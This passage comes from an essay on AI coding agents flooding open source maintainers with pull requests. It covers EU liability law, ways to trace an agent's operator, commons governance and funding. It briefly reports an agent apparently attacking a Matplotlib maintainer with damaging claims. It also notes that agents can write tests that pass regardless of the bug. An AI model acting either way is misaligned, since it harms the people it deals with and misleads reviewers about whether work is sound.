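The Cyber Resilience Act exempts people who only contribute code to a project they don't control. This protects volunteers who send an occasional patch, but it also covers an operator whose agent sends hundreds. Under the AI Act, someone who runs an agent as a hobby isn't a deployer. The AI Act's exception would probably have covered the anonymous operator in the Matplotlib case, who called the agent a social experiment.

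A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't at fault. The new version applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. It excludes free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for damage the product causes. An injured person could therefore claim against the company without finding out who wrote or merged the faulty patch. The directive doesn't entitle the maintainer to be paid for the hours spent reviewing that patch.

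Beyond these laws, an operator's liability depends on ordinary national law. Someone in Shambaugh's position might sue for defamation if an agent published damaging falsehoods. A negligence claim over a bad patch would be harder, because the maintainer chose to merge it and a company chose to use it before it harmed anyone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This suggests that blaming the agent is a poor defence, but that case involved a company and its customer, and maintainers are not usually customers of the operators. No court seems to have decided a case about an agent's pull request.

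A maintainer harmed by an agent would also have to find its operator. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude propose that coding-tool companies automatically link each agent's session log to its pull request. The log records the prompts and the changes the agent made, and at least one tool already saves it alongside the code. A complete log in the Matplotlib case might have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. But logs can contain private information, they miss code that people paste in from a chatbot, and an operator with something to hide can choose a tool that doesn't keep logs.

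A log doesn't necessarily identify an agent's operator. A platform could require a named person for every agent account, keep the name private, and contact that person after a serious complaint. Shambaugh could then have reached the operator without appealing on his blog and waiting six days, though criminals could still use stolen identities.

Baltes and colleagues also propose that hosting platforms give maintainers control over what they receive, and that AI toolmakers build verification into their products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting open source software doesn't by itself make a platform a distributor, so a site like GitHub or npm doesn't have to check packages merely because it hosts them. AI companies could act without waiting for a law, for example by having their agents look for a project's AI policy and stop if it bans them.

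### Whoever prompts gains, and the reviewer pays

The law leaves operators largely free to send unchecked patches, so their incentives matter. Baltes, Cheong and Treude compare the situation to the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of a shared pasture. Each herder gains the full benefit of adding another animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise.

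An operator might keep submitting an agent's work even when projects reject most of it. To use invented numbers, suppose that each pull request takes the operator two minutes, that projects merge one in twenty, and that a merged pull request on a public profile is worth an hour's effort to the operator. Twenty attempts take the operator 40 minutes and produce one merge worth an hour, so it makes sense to continue. If each review takes half an hour, maintainers spend ten hours on the same twenty attempts.

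The evidence that developers see it this way comes from *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers. It analysed 1,154 posts in 15 online discussions where people used the phrase "AI slop". One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. People who join a discussion about slop are likely to be annoyed by it, so the study is better evidence of how the burden arises than of how common it is.

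For remedies, the researchers turn to Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed shared resources successfully by making their own rules. They adapt her eight principles to software:

| Principle | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Contributors state which AI tools they used, what they checked by hand and how they tested it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | A documentation fix needs a short description, and a change to login code needs tests and a detailed explanation |
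| Collective choice | Contributors and reviewers set the requirements together |
| Monitoring | Tools run a new test on the old code, where it should fail, to show that it can detect the bug |
| Graduated sanctions | Maintainers return incomplete work first, and restrict people who repeatedly break the rules |
| Conflict resolution | Reviewers can ask contributors to explain a change, and contributors can appeal against a rejection |
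| Recognised right to organise | Platforms support projects' rules, and companies make their developers follow them |
| Nested governance | Foundations gather evidence across projects and take it to toolmakers and employers |

The test requirement is a particularly good idea because an agent can easily write a test that passes whether or not the bug is there, and running the test on the old code exposes this without taking up a maintainer's time.

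Other proposals fit volunteer projects less well. Sanctions that become stricter with each offence work on repeat offenders, but most of the accounts in Raskin and colleagues' study sent only one slop pull request. Appeals need a second person to hear them, and many projects have only one maintainer. The comparison with Hardin's pasture is also inexact because maintainers, unlike his herders, can keep outsiders out by closing pull requests to them, though they risk shutting out future reviewers.

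Baltes and colleagues also ask companies to give their developers working time to review changes in the open source projects they depend on. Companies that benefit from the reviewing would then pay for some of it. This might help more than a donation, because an overloaded project often needs another competent reviewer, and a lone maintainer can't easily hire one.

### Who pays at present

Alpha-Omega, a funding programme linked to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), pays for security work in major projects. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. The donors were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the money comes from companies whose agents send maintainers pull requests.

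GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund started in November 2024 with $1.25 million, enough to give 125 projects $10,000 each, along with security training. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs the Sovereign Tech Fund, invests more in each project. By late 2024 it had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, an average of almost €400,000 each.

These sums are small for the number of projects that matter. Giving $10,000 to each of the roughly 6,500 npm packages that have one maintainer and over a million monthly downloads would take $65 million, and GitHub's initial fund would have covered about one in fifty of them. Russ Cox, estimating the cost of the xz attack, priced a competent engineer at up to half a million dollars a year. At that upper rate, $10,000 buys about a week of work.

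Funders may also prefer new features to routine reviewing. A post on an Eclipse Foundation blog about a 2025 workshop argues that institutional funding leaves out maintenance. The organisations behind package registries have also asked for help with their costs, in the open letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025).

AI companies provide tools as well as money. But free scanning can create unpaid work if maintainers have to check the findings and finish the fixes, as with Anthropic's OSS Scanner at curl.

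The Cyber Resilience Act may create another source of money by letting the Commission set up voluntary security attestations, which are formal assessments of whether free software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Manufacturers that use the software could pay for them. One assessment could save many companies from repeating the same checks, though it would soon be out of date in a project that merges changes every day.

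### Whether paid maintainers follow better security practice

The best-known evidence on the effect of paying maintainers comes from Tidelift's 2024 survey, in which paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift had a commercial interest in that result, since paying maintainers was its business. Companies are also more likely to pay for projects that are already well run, and the survey couldn't separate that from the effect of pay.

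Still, the result is plausible, partly because Tidelift paid maintainers to meet agreed standards, which is close to the arrangement Depierre says he would accept. But the practices included things like having a plan for vulnerability reports, and a maintainer with such a plan can still miss a subtle fault in an agent's patch.

### What money could have changed at xz

If a company had paid Lasse Collin in 2021, he might have had more time for patches and felt less need for a stranger's help, and the complaints about slow progress would have been less persuasive. Paying an independent second maintainer would have been even more useful, since that person might have found the backdoor before Freund did. Microsoft wasn't paying Freund to check xz, but his job there gave him the skill and the occasion to notice the problem.

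Pay wouldn't have cured Collin's health problems or revealed who Jia Tan was. It might even have helped the attacker, because Jia Tan was doing most of the project's routine work by 2023. A funder that wanted to reward xz's most active maintainer could easily have paid the person preparing the backdoor.

Pay also doesn't stop the work from growing. Security reports overwhelmed even Stenberg, who is paid to work on curl full time. Money can buy more hours of review, but maintainers still can't see what an agent's operator asked for or switch the agent off. Stolen credentials are a danger to paid maintainers too.

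Under the argument from consent, nobody is entitled to rely on checking that a volunteer never agreed to do. A paid contract could supply that agreement by setting out which changes the maintainer will review, how carefully and for how long, and the customer could then rely on it. But some maintainers prefer to stay unpaid, and many of them would presumably turn down such a contract while companies went on using their code.
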